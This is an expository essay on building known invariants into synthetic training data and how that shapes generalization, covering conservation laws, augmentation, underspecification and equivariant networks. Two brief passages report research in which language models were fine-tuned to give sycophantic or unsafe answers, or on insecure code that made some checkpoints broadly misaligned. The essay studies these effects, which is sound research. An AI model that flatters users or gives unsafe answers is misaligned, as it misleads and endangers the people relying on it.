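# Enforcing known invariants in synthetic training data and the effect on generalization

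## What an invariant is and where training can put it

Synthetic training data come from a simulator, a transformation, a rule engine or another model, whereas ordinary training data come from observation. Whoever builds the generator can make every example obey a rule known in advance. An invariant is a rule that a property must stay the same, or a relation must hold, across a stated set of inputs, times or answers. For instance, a physics simulator can hold the energy of each simulated system constant, and a program that rotates photographs can give every rotated copy the label of the original. Researchers hope that a model trained on such data will obey the rule too. They also hope that it will become more accurate, or at least more predictable, on out-of-distribution inputs, which are drawn from a different distribution than the training examples.

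A dataset can satisfy a rule exactly while the function learned from it does not. The dataset is a finite list of inputs and correct outputs. The learned function returns an output for every possible input, and training selects it only for how closely it matches the list. The function still has small errors on the listed examples, and any of them may break the rule. A function that breaks the rule on other inputs may also fit the examples just as well as one that keeps it.

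### Three kinds of invariant

A symmetry is a set of input transformations that leave the correct output unchanged, or change it in a known way. In the unchanged case the formula is

f(gx) = f(x)

where x is an input, g a transformation and f the function. A mirrored photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat. Where the output ought to change along with the input, the property is equivariance, f(gx) = g f(x): rotate a picture of an arrow by 90° and the predicted direction should rotate by 90° as well.

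A conserved quantity is a number computed from a system's state that stays constant as the system evolves:

C(x_t) = C(x_0)

Here x_0 is the state at the start, x_t the state at time t, and C might be energy or total mass.

A consistency constraint relates several answers to each other. If p is the probability that a model assigns to a statement being true, then for any statement A

p(A) + p(not A) = 1

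A model can satisfy any of these formulas and still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has perfect mirror symmetry, a simulated planet that never moves conserves its energy, and a model that assigns 0.5 to every statement is consistent about negation. An invariant rules out some wrong functions but not all of them, so compliance and accuracy need separate measurements.

### One pendulum, four places to impose a rule

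von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, sorted the methods for adding prior knowledge to machine learning by the point at which the knowledge enters: the training data, the learning algorithm, the set of functions that the model's design can express, or the finished model's output. A frictionless pendulum makes the differences concrete. Its state consists of an angle θ from the vertical and an angular velocity ω, and in units where mass, length and gravity all equal 1 its energy is

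C(θ, ω) = ω²/2 + 1 − cos θ

Suppose a neural network receives a pendulum's present state and predicts its state a moment later. The rule is that both states have the same energy. The training data cover swings of up to 60° to either side.

The plainest option is to leave the network alone and make the training examples lawful. A good simulator produces pairs of states whose energies agree almost perfectly, and the network learns to reproduce them, closely but not exactly. A pendulum released at 60° passes its lowest point with ω = 1 and C = 0.5. If the network returns a speed 1% too high at that point, the energy comes out 2% too high. Ordinary training treats this error like an equally small error in the angle, which at the bottom of the swing hardly affects the energy at all. The guarantee therefore covers the examples themselves. It extends to the model's outputs only as far as the model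 reproduces those examples, and for a swing of 120° there is none. (When a model's outputs become its next inputs, such errors can also accumulate, which is the energy drift familiar from learned simulators.)

*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi, 2026) describes data that obey a known invariant as a practical way to build knowledge into a model without designing a custom architecture. It also proves that synthetic examples generated from a collected sample add no Fisher information (a measure of how precisely data determine an unknown parameter) beyond what the sample already held. For example, rotated copies of ten photographs provide no more evidence than the original ten. Rotating them adds the analyst's belief that orientation does not matter, and the copies are only as useful as that belief is accurate.

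A penalty puts the rule into the loss, the number that training reduces. For the pendulum the extra term could be

λ (C(f(x)) − C(x))²

with λ setting its weight. As von Rueden and colleagues point out about such terms, they depend only on the input and the learned function, so they need no correct answers. An engineer can evaluate this one on 120° swings that nobody has simulated. Still, the penalty guarantees nothing exactly. It makes energy errors smaller on average over the states where training applies it, by an amount that depends on λ. *Unifying physical systems' inductive biases in neural ODE using dynamics constraints* (2022), which tested penalties on a pendulum among other systems, names the weight as the method's main limitation: too low a value may not enforce the constraint, and too high a value may spoil the training.

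Architecture can do better. Let the network return only the next angle, and let a fixed formula compute the speed from the starting energy C₀:

|ω| = √(2(C₀ − 1 + cos θ))

Now no setting of the network's weights can change the energy beyond rounding error. This holds for every input, including 120° swings, unless the network returns a larger angle than the pendulum has the energy to reach, in which case the formula has no real solution. The designer also needs another way to determine the sign of ω. The network can still return the wrong angle, and the formula will then compute the speed for that wrong angle.

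The remaining option is to let an ordinary network predict without constraints and then move its prediction to the nearest state with the right energy. This enforces the right energy for any input and any network, however poorly trained, as long as the correction step succeeds. *Semi-Explicit Neural DAEs* (2025) projected each step back onto the permitted states and kept constraint errors below 10⁻¹⁰ on average, while uncorrected models diverged over time. *Projected Neural Differential Equations for Learning Constrained Dynamics* (2024) corrects the predicted direction of motion instead, which takes roughly 1.0 to 2.8 times as much computation as an unconstrained model. Its method can fail at states where the constraint equations stop being independent. For the pendulum, those states would be hanging motionless and balancing upside down, since no small nudge from either one changes the energy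 to first order. A corrected prediction can also have exactly the right energy and still be half a swing behind the true motion. Projection can also be part of the architecture, as in *Neural DAEs* (2022), which applies it at every layer of the network and uses a chain of four linked pendulums as a test problem.

*Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) compared three of these options on a climate problem. The networks learned from 42 million samples of a simulated atmosphere to predict how small-scale convection redistributes heat and water, subject to four conservation laws. A network trained on the data alone could violate the laws more than a linear regression did. Adding a penalty reduced the violations, but each increase in its weight made the predictions somewhat less accurate. A network with the laws built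 into its architecture satisfied them to about a billionth of a percent, and its average error was within 3% of the best unconstrained network's.

Beucler and colleagues also show algebraically why enforcing conservation laws improves accuracy less than one might expect. A conservation law constrains a sum, so a network can satisfy it with individual errors that cancel. In their experiments, enforcing the laws improved predictions of the total heating term in the energy equation, but not of its separate components or of precipitation. They add that a network that satisfies the laws may still generalize badly far outside its training set, for example to the tropics of a warmer climate.

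### Abu-Mostafa's hints

The practice of training on examples of a rule, and not only on examples of the answer, goes back to Yaser Abu-Mostafa, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology who introduced "learning from hints" in a 1990 paper in the *Journal of Complexity*. A hint is a known property of the function that the model should learn. Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, defined it formally as a set of functions that includes the target, which means that each additional hint can narrow the candidates. To teach an invariance, the method draws a pair of inputs x and x′ on which the target must agree and charges the model g an error of

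(g(x) − g(x′))²

If the hint is that the target f is an odd function, so f(−x) = −f(x), the model g's error on the hint is (g(x) + g(−x))². We can compute this error without knowing the correct value of f(x).

That omission makes "virtual examples" possible. In a *Scientific American* article, Abu-Mostafa (1995) illustrated them with a system that approves credit cards. If two applicants are identical except for salary and the system approves the one who earns less, it must also approve the one who earns more. Neither applicant has to exist, and nobody has to know whether either would repay, because the training step checks only whether the two decisions follow this rule. Similarly, shifted pictures of chairs and faces can help teach a tree recognizer that position is irrelevant. Abu-Mostafa drew virtual inputs for problems with few variables. Random noise doesn't look like a photograph,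 so *Generative Hints* (Dimnaku, Abu-Mostafa and Kavranoglu, 2025) revived the method for photographs by using generated images.

Abu-Mostafa's 1992 paper treats the ordinary training examples as one more hint and minimizes a weighted sum of all the errors. He notes that giving a hint a larger weight has the same effect as drawing more examples of it. Todd Leen later found a similar equivalence between adding transformed copies of the inputs to a dataset and training on the original data with a penalty on the squared difference between the outputs for x and gx. Imposing a symmetry through data is therefore closely related to imposing it through the loss. Both act on a sample of inputs, unlike building the symmetry into the architecture. Abu-Mostafa acknowledges that building a hint directly into the model realizes its full benefit, and he intends his method for cases where a designer cannot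 do this.

Abu-Mostafa's group tested a symmetry hint on forecasts of the dollar against four currencies. The hint was that if a pattern in the dollar's price history implies a certain movement in the dollar, the same pattern in the foreign currency's history should imply the same movement in that currency. Profit rose in all four markets. An uninformative hint made of random information left performance about the same as with no hint, and a deliberately false hint made it deteriorate rapidly, since the procedure enforces a rule whether or not it is true.

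Abu-Mostafa also proposed judging a hint by how reliably one can infer that a model's actual error is small from the fact that it satisfies the hints. The same standard applies to invariants generally. The inference fails for the constant classifier and the motionless planet.

### Accurate and predictable are different

Generalization can become more accurate or more predictable, and people easily confuse the two. It is accurate if the model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs are close to correct. It is predictable if someone can say before testing how the model will behave on a specified class of unseen inputs, whether or not that behavior is good. The invented figures below show average errors, in degrees, for pendulum networks from three training recipes. Each recipe runs four times with a different random seed each time, the number that fixes the network's initial weights and the order of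 its examples.

| Recipe | Test condition | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Swings up to 60°, as in training | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| A | Swings of 120° | 3 | 28 | 9 | 20 |
| B | Swings up to 60°, as in training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| B | Swings of 120° | 15 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| C | Swings up to 60°, as in training | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| C | Swings of 120° | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

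Recipes A and B have the same average error on wide swings, 15°. An engineer who has seen four networks from recipe B can guess how a fifth will do, and can either leave a margin for the error or avoid using the network on wide swings. A fifth network from recipe A might be excellent or useless, and its performance on familiar swings wouldn't show which. Only recipe C is both accurate and predictable. However, agreement between seeds helps predict error only in the condition already tested. Forecasting the error at 150° would also require a regularity that relates error in one condition to error in another.

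Real experiments provide results for parts of this table. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) trained five pairs of networks on a block-pushing task, each pair with one ordinary network and one with equivariance built in. In every pair, the ordinary network's error was higher on unfamiliar orientations than on familiar ones, by between 4.5° and 15.2°. The equivariant network's error changed by between −3.8° and +0.3°. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (2026) includes a counterpart to Recipe B. The models' outputs drifted from the intended distribution of a physical quantity, but the drift matched a prediction across three seeds.

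The spread of bad behavior in language models can also be predictable. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models (trained them further on a small, chosen dataset) to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, then measured the same behavior in others. After a standard statistical transformation of the rates, a straight line related the rate inside the training domain to the rate outside it, and different models fell on roughly the same line. When the line was fitted without one model and used to forecast that model's behavior, it typically accounted for 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe answers, which matter more.

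### Underspecification

Recipe A is underspecified. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses that term for a training procedure that can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones. The paper distinguishes underspecification, which gives identically trained models different defects, from the older explanation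 for such failures, a structural mismatch between training and use, which should give them the same defects, as in recipe B.

D'Amour and colleagues generated synthetic data from the standard model of an epidemic, which divides a population of fixed size N into susceptible, infected and recovered people, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. They then fitted β and D to the early infections, which grow at the rate β − 1/D. The data determine only that rate. An epidemic with β = 1.3 per day and D = 1 day and one with β = 0.4 per day and D = 10 days both start out growing at 0.3 per day, but under the model the first peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once and the second with about 40%. Every simulated example obeys the model's equations, the fitted model has those equations built in, and both forecasts conserve the total population. The forecast is still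 undetermined, because the total population stays constant whatever β and D are. Epidemiologists use outside evidence to help estimate D, such as data on how the virus behaves in patients.

More recent work finds the same problem in language models built the way developers now build them, by general pretraining and then fine-tuning. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints from a pretraining run more misaligned in their general behavior and others slightly safer. Even the direction of the effect depended on where pretraining had stopped.

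Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied the problem with synthetic data that follow a known geometry. They trained small language models on strings that state relations, such as distances, among 5,175 cities, but never the cities' coordinates. They pretrained 278 models that differed only in seed, fine-tuned each to compute angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested them on combinations that crossed the two groups. The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the cross-group test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Models that failed this test fitted the fine-tuning task as well as those that passed. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only 2 were among the 15 that generalized best.

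Yang and Park trained weak models to match a strong model's predictions, but cross-group accuracy stayed at the floor. It rose to about 0.28 when they trained the weak models to match the strong model's internal representation of the cities instead. In a separate version of the experiment, they fed each city's true coordinates into the network throughout training, and average cross-group accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. It stayed at 0.17 when they shuffled the coordinates so that each city had a consistent but wrong position.

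## Symmetry taught through transformed examples

Symmetries are the easiest invariants to write into training data, because a few lines of code can rotate, mirror or shift as many examples as a developer wants. Data augmentation adds these transformed copies to the training set, each with the label that the symmetry implies. If the symmetry is false for some inputs, their copies carry wrong labels. Even if it is true, the model may fail to apply it to inputs that the developer did not transform.

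### Averaging over a group

In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) treat augmentation as an average over a group. A group is a set of transformations in which doing any two in a row is equivalent to doing one from the set, and each can be undone by one from the set. For example, rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. The orbit of an image is the set of all its transformed versions, which here are the image in its four orientations.

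In practice a training program picks a random transformation g each time it uses an example x. On average it then minimizes

L̄(θ, x) = average over g of L(θ, gx)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss, and x for an input together with its label. If the group is infinite, like the rotations by any angle, the average runs over a uniformly random angle.

To see why this helps, suppose the symmetry is exactly true, in the sense that transformed data have the same distribution as the original data. Let h(x) be any number computed from an example, such as its loss, and let h̄(x) be the average of h over the orbit of x. Since gx has the same distribution as x, h(gx) has the same mean and variance as h(x). The law of total variance then gives

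Var h(x) = Var h̄(x) + E[variance of h within the orbit of x]

The last term cannot be negative, so averaging over the orbit never increases the variance, and it reduces the variance whenever h differs between transformed versions of the same example. Averaging does not change the mean. With less noise in the loss and its gradient, the trained model depends less on which examples were sampled. This gain comes from assuming that the symmetry holds, because the copies contain no new information.

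A false symmetry adds bias, and a small regression problem shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose we measure some quantity n times at x = 1 and n times at x = −1, with noise of variance s². Without augmentation, the least-squares estimate at each point is the mean of its own n measurements, and its expected squared error is s²/n. Now suppose we assume mirror symmetry and copy every measurement to the other side. Both estimates become the mean of all 2n measurements, which halves the variance. But if the true values differ by d, each estimate is also off by d/2, and the expected squared error is

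s²/(2n) + d²/4

Augmentation with a slightly false symmetry helps only while n, the number of measurements per side, is below 2s²/d², which is 12.5 when s = 1 and d = 0.4. At n = 4 augmentation lowers the error from 0.25 to 0.165, but at n = 100 it raises the error from 0.01 to 0.045.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version. When the symmetry is only approximate, averaging still lowers the variance, but it adds a bias that depends on how far the distribution of the transformed data is from that of the original data. *The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) bounds the gap between training and test error using the largest distance that any of the transformations can move an input. Transformations that move inputs only slightly do little to stop a model from memorizing its examples, while very large ones do more to stop it but make the training data less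 like the data the model will see in use.

### When a 6 becomes a 9

Handwritten digits are the standard example of a false symmetry, since a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of all ten digits and gives each image a half turn with probability q, without changing its label. Assume that a turned 6 looks exactly like a 9, although real handwriting leaves some clues. Among the training images that look like a 6, a share 1 − q are unturned 6s labeled 6, and a share q are turned 9s labeled 9. The loss is lowest when the classifier's predicted probabilities equal these shares.

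At q = 0.5, which is full augmentation over the group of half turns, the classifier can only guess between 6 and 9, however much data it is trained on. It gets half of these digits wrong, and since they make up a fifth of the images, it loses ten percentage points of accuracy. It still satisfies f(gx) = f(x) perfectly, so measuring compliance alone would not reveal the problem. At q = 0.1, it would still choose the right digit but would assign only 90% probability to the correct label for every clear 6. Building the symmetry into the architecture is worse, because the network must then return the same output for a 6 and a 9 whatever its training data contain.

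Rotating a 6 by 180° turns it into a 9, so training digits are usually rotated by small angles only. This works because the trained classifier is only approximately invariant. If f(gx) = f(x) held exactly for every image and every rotation of up to 15°, twelve 15° rotations in a row would turn a 6 into a 9 without changing its label. Any good digit classifier must therefore change its output under some small rotation between the 6 and the 9.

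Sometimes only an expert in the subject can tell that a symmetry is false. Dimnaku and colleagues developed Generative Hints, a method that applies symmetries to generated images. They used changes in brightness and contrast for photographs of cars and birds, but not for chest X-rays, where brightness can have clinical meaning. They also left out cropping for the X-rays because it might remove the diseased part of the image.

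### Enforcing a symmetry on generated images

Ordinary augmentation transforms only the labeled examples that a developer already has. Dimnaku and colleagues tested whether it helps to enforce the same symmetry on new images too. For each task, they trained the image generator StyleGAN3 on the training photographs. They then trained a classifier by alternating a normal step on labeled photographs with a step on newly generated images. In the second step, they transformed each generated image and penalized the difference between the classifier's predictions before and after the transformation.

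The baseline classifier trained on labeled photographs augmented with the same kinds of transformation, so the comparison isolates the effect of the hints better than a baseline without augmentation would. The group tuned the general training settings for the baseline and kept them when adding the hints. It tested two architectures on four sets of photographs (cars, aircraft, birds and flowers) with three types of transformation: small rotations, shifts and flips; changes in brightness, contrast and saturation; and crops. It ran each experiment with five seeds.

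The extra step almost eliminated violations of the symmetry. Disagreement between predictions for an image and its transformed version ranged from 0.18 to 0.77 for the baselines. With hints, it was below 0.001 in all eight combinations of architecture and dataset, and below one millionth in four of them. Accuracy also rose in all eight, but only by 0.07 to 1.32 percentage points. For one architecture on the aircraft photographs, disagreement fell from 0.72 to 0.0000002 while accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.1%. On the chest X-rays, the average error fell by 1.3%, but results for two of the nine categories got slightly worse.

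Accuracy rose so little because most of the difficulty of these tasks has little to do with the symmetries. For example, a classifier can confuse two similar aircraft equally in every crop and at every brightness.

In this experiment, the researchers measured violations on images from the same generator they had used for training, and they didn't test out-of-distribution images. They also never applied the penalty to real photographs, so we can't tell whether the accuracy gains came from the explicit penalty, the additional images or the additional training steps. One experiment suggests that the invariance carries over to real images of the same kind. When the researchers trained X-ray classifiers with the penalty alone, the correlation between violations on generated and real X-rays was 0.91 for a good generator and near zero for poor ones. On the car photographs, hints from the worst generator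 left accuracy at the baseline's 91.1%, while hints from the best raised it to 92.1%.

### A digit without its upright pose

All these methods apply a symmetry to every class. Developers of synthetic data can rarely transform everything, so it would be much more useful if a model could learn a symmetry from some classes and apply it to the rest. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) tested whether networks can do this, using rotated digits.

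One experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with every image rotated to N evenly spaced angles. The training set omitted all upright images of one digit, say 5, but included 5s at every other angle and the other nine digits at every angle. A network that had learned from those nine digits that rotation preserves a digit's identity should recognize an upright 5.

With eight angles, three common architectures failed to generalize to the missing pose: a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They did about as well on new images of the kinds they had trained on as on the training set, but their accuracy on the missing pose, averaged over all ten choices of digit, was considerably lower. The test is also unfair for 6 and 9. When upright 9s are missing, the training set still contains 6s rotated by 180 degrees, which look just like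 upright 9s but are labeled 6. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually with the number of angles, and with enough angles the networks succeeded.

Perin and Deny explain this with the theory of infinitely wide networks. Training such a network is equivalent to kernel regression, which predicts a new input's label from the training labels and a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the kernel k(x, x′). The architecture determines the kernel before training begins.

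Suppose we rotate an image A with label +1 and an image B with label −1 to N angles each, and place the 2N results around a ring so that As and Bs alternate. If the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are on the ring, then each row of the similarity matrix K is the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of K are waves around the ring. The labels +1, −1, +1, −1, ... form the fastest possible wave, with eigenvalue λ_N.

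Now remove one image and predict its label from the others. By a standard identity for kernel regression, the error at a missing point i with label +1 is

error = (K⁻¹y)_i / (K⁻¹)_ii

where y is the list of all labels. Since y is an eigenvector, the numerator is 1/λ_N. All diagonal entries of K⁻¹ are equal, so each is the average of 1/λ over all the eigenvalues. This gives the formula in the paper:

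error = (1/λ_N) / average(1/λ)

The prediction has the correct sign whenever the error is below 1.

The smallest case has four images: A, B, and a half-turned copy of each. Each image has similarity 1 to itself, a to both images of the other class, and b to its own half-turned copy. The eigenvalues of the similarity matrix are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b, and the last corresponds to the alternating labels. The values of a and b in this table are invented, and the predictions follow from the formula.

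| Similarity to the other class (a) | Similarity to own half-turned copy (b) | Prediction for the missing A (correct: +1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −2.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | approaching 1 | approaching 1 |

In the first row, the missing image resembles the other class more than its own rotated copy, and the prediction is badly wrong. Separating the classes makes the prediction nearly correct. Making the rotated copy more similar to the missing image improves the prediction further. Sampling more angles has a comparable effect on real digits, because the closest training image is then a smaller rotation away from the missing one. The last row corresponds to an architecture with the symmetry built in, which treats an image and its rotated copy as the same input.

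In every row, the training set contains B in both poses, but the calculation does not use that fact to infer anything about A. It uses the images of B only through their similarity to the images of A. This is why Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their designers have not built in. These networks succeed on the missing pose when nearby examples are enough, but rotated versions of a digit are often not near each other. For example, an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

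Real digits do not alternate evenly around a ring, so Perin and Deny had to average the similarities to make the formula apply. The formula still closely tracked the exact errors of infinitely wide fully connected networks on pairs of digit images. A version for all ten digits reproduced how an ordinary trained network's accuracy gradually rose as the number of angles grew. The theory also covers a successful case, a convolutional network that averages its features over the whole image before classifying it. This network is exactly invariant to wraparound shifts, and it made no errors on digits at positions where it had not seen them in training. Its architecture does not guarantee invariance to rotation, and its error on unseen rotations was low but not zero.

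The main limitation of the theory is that it assumes a fixed kernel. Networks of realistic size can change their internal measure of similarity during training, and Perin and Deny say they cannot rule out that such networks learn some symmetries. They also cite methods that train on pairs of an image and its transformed version, which generalize rotations somewhat to new classes of object. Still, all three ordinary networks in their experiment failed, and that result does not depend on the theory. Until there is better evidence, someone who builds synthetic data should transform every class rather than expect a symmetry to transfer from the classes that display it to those that do not.

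### Ensembles trained on every transformation

An ensemble is a collection of networks that start from different random weights and whose predictions are averaged. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove that if the training set contains every transformation of every example, an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant at every moment of training and for every input, including inputs that look nothing like the training data. This result applies to the averaged prediction, not to any single network.

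For fully connected networks and an invariant label, the proof takes a few lines. The ensemble's prediction has the form

f̄(x) = Σ_i k(x, x_i) c_i

where the x_i are the training inputs and the coefficients c_i depend on the training set. The kernel does not change when we transform both of its inputs, so k(gx, x_i) = k(x, g⁻¹x_i). With full augmentation, g⁻¹x_i is another training input with the same label, and it also has the same coefficient because the whole training set is symmetric. The sum for f̄(gx) therefore contains the same terms as the sum for f̄(x) in a different order, and the two are equal. Removing the upright 5s from the training set would break the reordering step, which is why this proof is consistent with the failure that Perin and Deny found.

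*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the assumption of infinite width. For example, with mirror reflection, every set of starting weights has a mirror-image set that computes the mirror-image function, and a suitable random initialization makes the two equally likely. If the training data contain every example in both orientations, the two networks remain mirror images of each other throughout training. Each may become biased toward one orientation, but the biases cancel when the ensemble's outputs are averaged.

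That proof has several conditions:

- The distribution of starting weights must be symmetric. Ordinary Gaussian initialization can satisfy this.
- The architecture must not favor one orientation. A convolutional network whose filters cover an asymmetric patch of pixels fails the condition.
- The nonlinear functions between layers must themselves be equivariant.
- The group must be compact, which includes all rotations but excludes unlimited shifts.
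- Augmentation must draw uniformly from the whole group. Drawing transformations at random during training is enough.

Even then, the theorem applies to the exact average over all possible initializations and training runs, which a finite ensemble only approximates. For infinitely wide networks, Gerken and Kessel show that the number of networks sufficient to come within δ of that average grows as 1/δ².

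Their experiments suggest that the approximation can be good. They trained networks to predict the energy of a small grid of magnetic spins, which does not change when the grid makes a quarter turn. On random inputs far outside the training distribution, the predictions of single networks varied across rotations by 82% of a typical energy, compared with 0.8% for large ensembles. They also trained image classifiers on photographs of clothing rotated to 16 angles and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, an ensemble of 100 networks gave the same answer for 15.2 of the 16 rotations of a digit, compared with 12.8 for single networks with the same augmentation and 15.1 for a network with rotational equivariance built in.

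None of these classifiers could label the digits correctly, since every available label was an item of clothing. Outside its training distribution, the ensemble gains only consistency across orientations of the same input, which is all the proofs guarantee.

### Equal error is not low error

A model with exact equivariance built in comes with a guarantee about its error as well as its outputs. Hongbo Wang proves it in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*. Let F predict the next state y of some system from its present state x, and let g be a rotation. The theorem needs three assumptions. The model is equivariant, so F(gx) = gF(x). Rotation preserves lengths, so ‖gv‖ = ‖v‖. And the world has the symmetry too, so if y follows x, then gy follows gx. The error on the rotated example is then

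‖F(gx) − gy‖ = ‖gF(x) − gy‖ = ‖g(F(x) − y)‖ = ‖F(x) − y‖

This holds for every example, so the average error on any dataset equals the average error on a rotated copy of it. The error measured at familiar orientations is therefore also the error at all the others.

The derivation does not depend on training, so an equivariant network with random weights, or one that has learned badly, also has equal error at every orientation. In one of Wang's three-dimensional tests, the equivariant network's relative error was 0.43 at all orientations, where 1 is the error from predicting that nothing will change. An ordinary network with the same data reached 0.22 at the orientations it had trained on. The difference was larger when two objects exerted forces on each other, with errors of 0.30 for the equivariant network and 0.07 for the ordinary one, because the equivariant network's layers could not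 represent the products of vectors that the forces required.

The benefit appears at unfamiliar orientations. The table gives each network's error at unfamiliar orientations divided by its error at familiar ones, so 1 means the error doesn't increase. The augmented networks trained on rotations from the whole group.

| Test | Equivariant | Ordinary | Ordinary with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
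| Pushing a block (simulator) | 1.00 | 12.7 | – |
| Rotating 3D point clouds | 1.00 | 17.2 | – |
| Movements of a real robot arm | 1.00 | 11.4 | – |
| Synthetic 2D motion | 1.00 | 67 | 1.06 |
| Synthetic 3D motion | 1.00 | 951 | 1.46 |
| Planning rotations of 3D point clouds | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.07 |

The theorem determines the values in the first column, so they only confirm that the code is correct. In the other two columns, ordinary networks deteriorated severely when they trained on a limited range of orientations, and augmentation removed most of the deterioration. In the planning test, where a program used each network to choose a series of actions, the small deterioration that remained with augmentation was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.008 to 1.119).

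Augmentation did not make the networks exactly equivariant. In the synthetic tests, the output for a rotated input still differed from the rotated output for the original input by 5% to 8% of the output's size, compared with about one part in ten million for the equivariant networks. An error of a few percent may be harmless for average accuracy, but a proof that relies on the identity F(gx) = gF(x) needs exact equivariance.

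Developers can also get close to exact equivariance without a special architecture, by averaging an ordinary network's outputs over a group:

f_avg(x) = average over g of g⁻¹f(gx)

This function is exactly equivariant for the rotations in the average, but it requires running the network once for each. Wang tried it on the synthetic 3D task. Averages over 4, 12 and 60 rotations gave error ratios of 466, 96 and 1.16, so only the largest average was useful. Rotating each input to a standard orientation, predicting, and rotating the result back took much less computation and matched the precision of the equivariant architecture. However, this method becomes unreliable for nearly symmetric objects, which have no clear standard orientation.

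All of these experiments ran on a laptop. Wang also built the synthetic worlds from the same mathematical components as the equivariant networks, which probably makes those networks' errors lower than they would be elsewhere. The robot data don't have that problem, but they come from only 40 recordings, and the unfamiliar orientations are mathematical rotations of those recordings rather than new arm movements.

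### Breaking the symmetry on purpose

The theorem assumes a perfectly symmetric world. Wang broke the symmetry by adding a motion of adjustable strength along one fixed direction in the laboratory. An equivariant network cannot represent this motion because it cannot single out a direction that is not in its input. The test combined five strengths with five sizes of training set, and each training set covered a limited range of orientations.

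With 512 training examples, the equivariant network's relative error over all orientations rose from 0.44 in the symmetric world to 0.84 in the most asymmetric one, while the ordinary network's fell from 2.25 to 0.94. The added motion has the same direction at every object orientation, so a network can learn it without examples of unfamiliar orientations. The equivariant network was ahead in 24 of the 25 combinations and nearly tied in the other. The differences were small where the symmetry was broken most, and with five seeds no single difference was statistically significant. At familiar orientations, the ordinary network was better at every strength.

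So enforcing a substantially false rule still worked at least as well as enforcing none, when the alternative was to extrapolate without any information about the unfamiliar orientations. This comparison did not include augmentation because, in the asymmetric world, a rotated copy of a valid example shows the object moving in a way it would not really move. To test the networks fairly, Wang had to run the simulator again at new orientations instead of rotating old results. A developer with a simulator can do the same for training data. New simulations have correct labels even when the symmetry does not hold, unlike transformed copies.

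A network can also be partly equivariant. Wang added an ordinary network to an equivariant one and penalized the size of the ordinary part. With a weak penalty, the combination fitted the most asymmetric worlds hundreds of times better than the equivariant network alone. But its error at unfamiliar orientations was then 34 to 71 times its error at familiar ones, about as bad as the ordinary network's.

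### Whether scale removes the advantage

In the 2024 paper *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Johann Brehmer and colleagues tested a common argument against built-in symmetries, that large ordinary models will learn them anyway given enough data and computation. They used simulated collisions and other interactions of rigid bodies. As Wang summarizes their results, equivariant models needed fewer training examples, but ordinary models with augmentation closed that gap when they trained for long enough. When the models used the same amount of computation, the equivariant ones were better at every budget tested.

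In Wang's later, far smaller experiments, the effect of more data depended on whether it covered all orientations. When augmentation covered them all, the ordinary network's error fell as the number of examples grew and eventually dropped below the equivariant network's, but its outputs remained hundreds of thousands of times further from exact equivariance. When training covered only some orientations, more examples of those orientations helped at first and then did harm. In one series, the ordinary network's relative error over all orientations fell from 2.25 with 512 examples to about 0.6 with 2,048, then rose to 0.96 with 8,192, as the network fitted the orientations it had trained on more closely.

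Larger networks did not solve this either. Wang trained networks with up to 313 times as many parameters as the equivariant network, on up to 16 times as many examples, with augmentation over half of the circle. Error at the uncovered orientations was 30 times the error at the covered ones for the smallest network and dataset, and 49 times for the largest. The ratio grew because error at the covered orientations fell faster. In three dimensions, larger networks did somewhat better, but the ratio never fell below 41. These networks are tiny by current standards, so much larger models might extrapolate better. The result agrees with what Perin and Deny found for missing poses, using different networks and a different task.

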